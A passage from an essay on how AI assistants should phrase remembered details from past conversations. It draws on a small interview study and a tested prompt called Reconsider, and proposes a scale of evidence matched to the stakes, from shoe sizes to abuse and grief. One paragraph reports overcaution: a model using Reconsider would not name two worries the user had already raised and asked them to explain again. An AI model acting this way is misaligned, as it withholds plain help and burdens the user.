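Those replies are longer than the poor ones, and an assistant that worded everything this way would be exhausting. *Forensic Interview Techniques in Child Sexual Abuse Cases* describes ten phases in the NICHD protocol, including ground rules and practice at describing an event. A user who asks which lens fits their camera wouldn't want to go through anything like that.

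Some users also dislike being told that the AI remembers. For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed eight people who used AI companions or assistants, mostly for role-play or company, about times when the AI had remembered or forgotten something. One praised the question "Has the jasmine batch you made last time dried yet?" because the companion returned to a shared activity without announcing that it remembered. Another liked it when a character silently put the user's hand in his pocket, as he had done before.

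Eight people can't show what most users want, and a companion in a story has a different job from an assistant answering a question about Leeds. But the jasmine question sounds natural because it takes the jasmine for granted, just as "the broken headlight" did. The question shows attention if the user made the jasmine, but if the system has confused her with a character in one of her stories, it suggests an afternoon that never happened. It is therefore safe for an assistant to blend a memory into the conversation only when the user clearly said it.

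An assistant can also mention its source unobtrusively. "How did the jasmine you told me about turn out?" is hardly longer than the original, and it shows where the detail came from. "I remember that you made jasmine!" draws attention to the memory without giving any evidence for it. The interviewees objected mainly to this kind of display, so assistants may be able to give sources without annoying people like them, though Guo and colleagues did not test that.

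The interviewees also objected to fixed labels. One said the AI treated them as "introverted" in every situation, though they were sometimes outgoing. Another often talked about their troubles, and the AI concluded that they wanted someone to listen rather than advise. "I do not need him to be a listener," they said. The users' preferences agree with the rules here. "You asked me for help with three deadlines in March" is a better record than "You find work overwhelming," and it is less irritating to hear.

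Careful wording doesn't help if an assistant brings up a memory at the wrong moment. One person was happily singing karaoke when their AI companion asked, "are you okay?", because they had been low two days earlier. Another asked for something iced, and the companion reminded them to avoid cold drinks. Guo and colleagues used such cases to write a set of instructions called Reconsider. Under these instructions, a model checks whether a memory is still valid, whether the user permits its use, whether it adds anything, whether this is the right moment, and how much can be inferred from it. The model then ignores the memory, uses it without mentioning it, mentions it, or asks the user first.

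The researchers tested Reconsider on 80 invented scenarios with five models. Two AI judges, but no users, compared the replies with ordinary ones. Overall, one judge preferred Reconsider more often than the ordinary reply by 15 percentage points, and the other by 23. The results were unclear for the GPT and Claude models, and the two judges often disagreed.

One of the failures shows that an assistant can be too cautious. A user who had been worrying about a delayed project and a lease wrote that "that thing" was keeping them awake. With Reconsider, the model Grok said it couldn't tell what they meant and asked them to explain. In its ordinary reply, Grok named both worries and asked which one the user meant, and both judges preferred this. They were probably right, because the user had already mentioned both worries, so naming them suggested nothing new, and someone who hasn't slept shouldn't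 have to explain everything again. An open question is best for finding out what happened, but if the assistant only needs to know which of two recorded things the user means, it can offer both.

### Matching the wording to the stakes

An assistant should decide how much of its evidence to show based on how much harm a mistake could do and how easily the user would notice it. Someone whose assistant has the wrong camera model will find out when the lens doesn't fit, but the woman may never learn that she wasn't relieved. The scale below is an untested proposal based on that difference.

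| What the question is about | What the reply should show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A camera model or a shoe size | The answer, with the source available on request | "That lens fits your camera." |
| An ordinary event, such as a meal out | A brief mention of the source | "You mentioned going there in March." |
| A reason or feeling that may affect a decision | The date, the user's own words and any important gap | "You typed 'relieved, I suppose' after I asked how you felt." |
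| Abuse, a legal dispute, health or grief | The original messages, no guesses, and somewhere else to check | "These are the three messages you sent me about the flat that week." |

Legal disputes and health questions are the simpler cases in the last row, because other records often exist. A tenant can compare their messages with the landlord's emails, and a patient can ring the clinic to confirm a dose. The assistant should tell them to make these checks even when its own record looks clear, because a transcript can contain "fifty" where the doctor said "fifteen".

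Abuse is harder, since there may be no other record. If a user says that something about a childhood holiday has always bothered them, the assistant should neither suggest what it might have been nor reassure them that nothing happened. It can ask them to say more in their own words and save exactly what they write. That first account could matter later to the user, a therapist or a court, and suggestions from the assistant would spoil it. An assistant isn't a trained interviewer, so it should also tell the user where to find one. The Australian Psychological Society's *Investigative interviewing techniques* distinguishes therapy, which is about exploration and insight, from investigative interviewing, which is about accurate accounts of events. A user in this position may want both, and help with one can harm the other.

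When a user is grieving, the assistant may need to offer less evidence and be more tactful. Someone who asks for a story about their grandmother may want comfort, and a footnote on every sentence would get in the way. The assistant can instead label the whole story once, by saying "I'll make up the details, but keep to what you've told me about her." If it isn't clear that the user wants to talk about her, even asking permission can be painful, because the question "Shall I mention your grandmother?" already brings her up. Guo and colleagues suggest asking in a way that doesn't reveal the content and is easy to decline.

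Some people need more care at every level. The Méndez Principles note that age and intellectual or psychosocial disabilities can make people more suggestible. The woman's father in the earlier example has dementia, so even though the question is only about a visit, the assistant should say "I don't know whether she came on Sunday. Shall we ring her?" rather than guess either way.

An assistant can't always tell when a question belongs higher up the scale. The woman might have asked about Leeds out of curiosity and received the offer from the other city a month later. So the system should store the original words, the date and the source for everything, even things it mentions only briefly, so that the reply can be short and the evidence is still available when she needs it.

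Users can try this without waiting for companies to adopt it. ChatGPT's custom instructions let people say how it should respond, and someone could take a minute to add: "When you mention my past, quote what I typed and give the date. If you're guessing, say so." That may not always work, since ChatGPT can quote the user accurately only if the system retrieves the original words.
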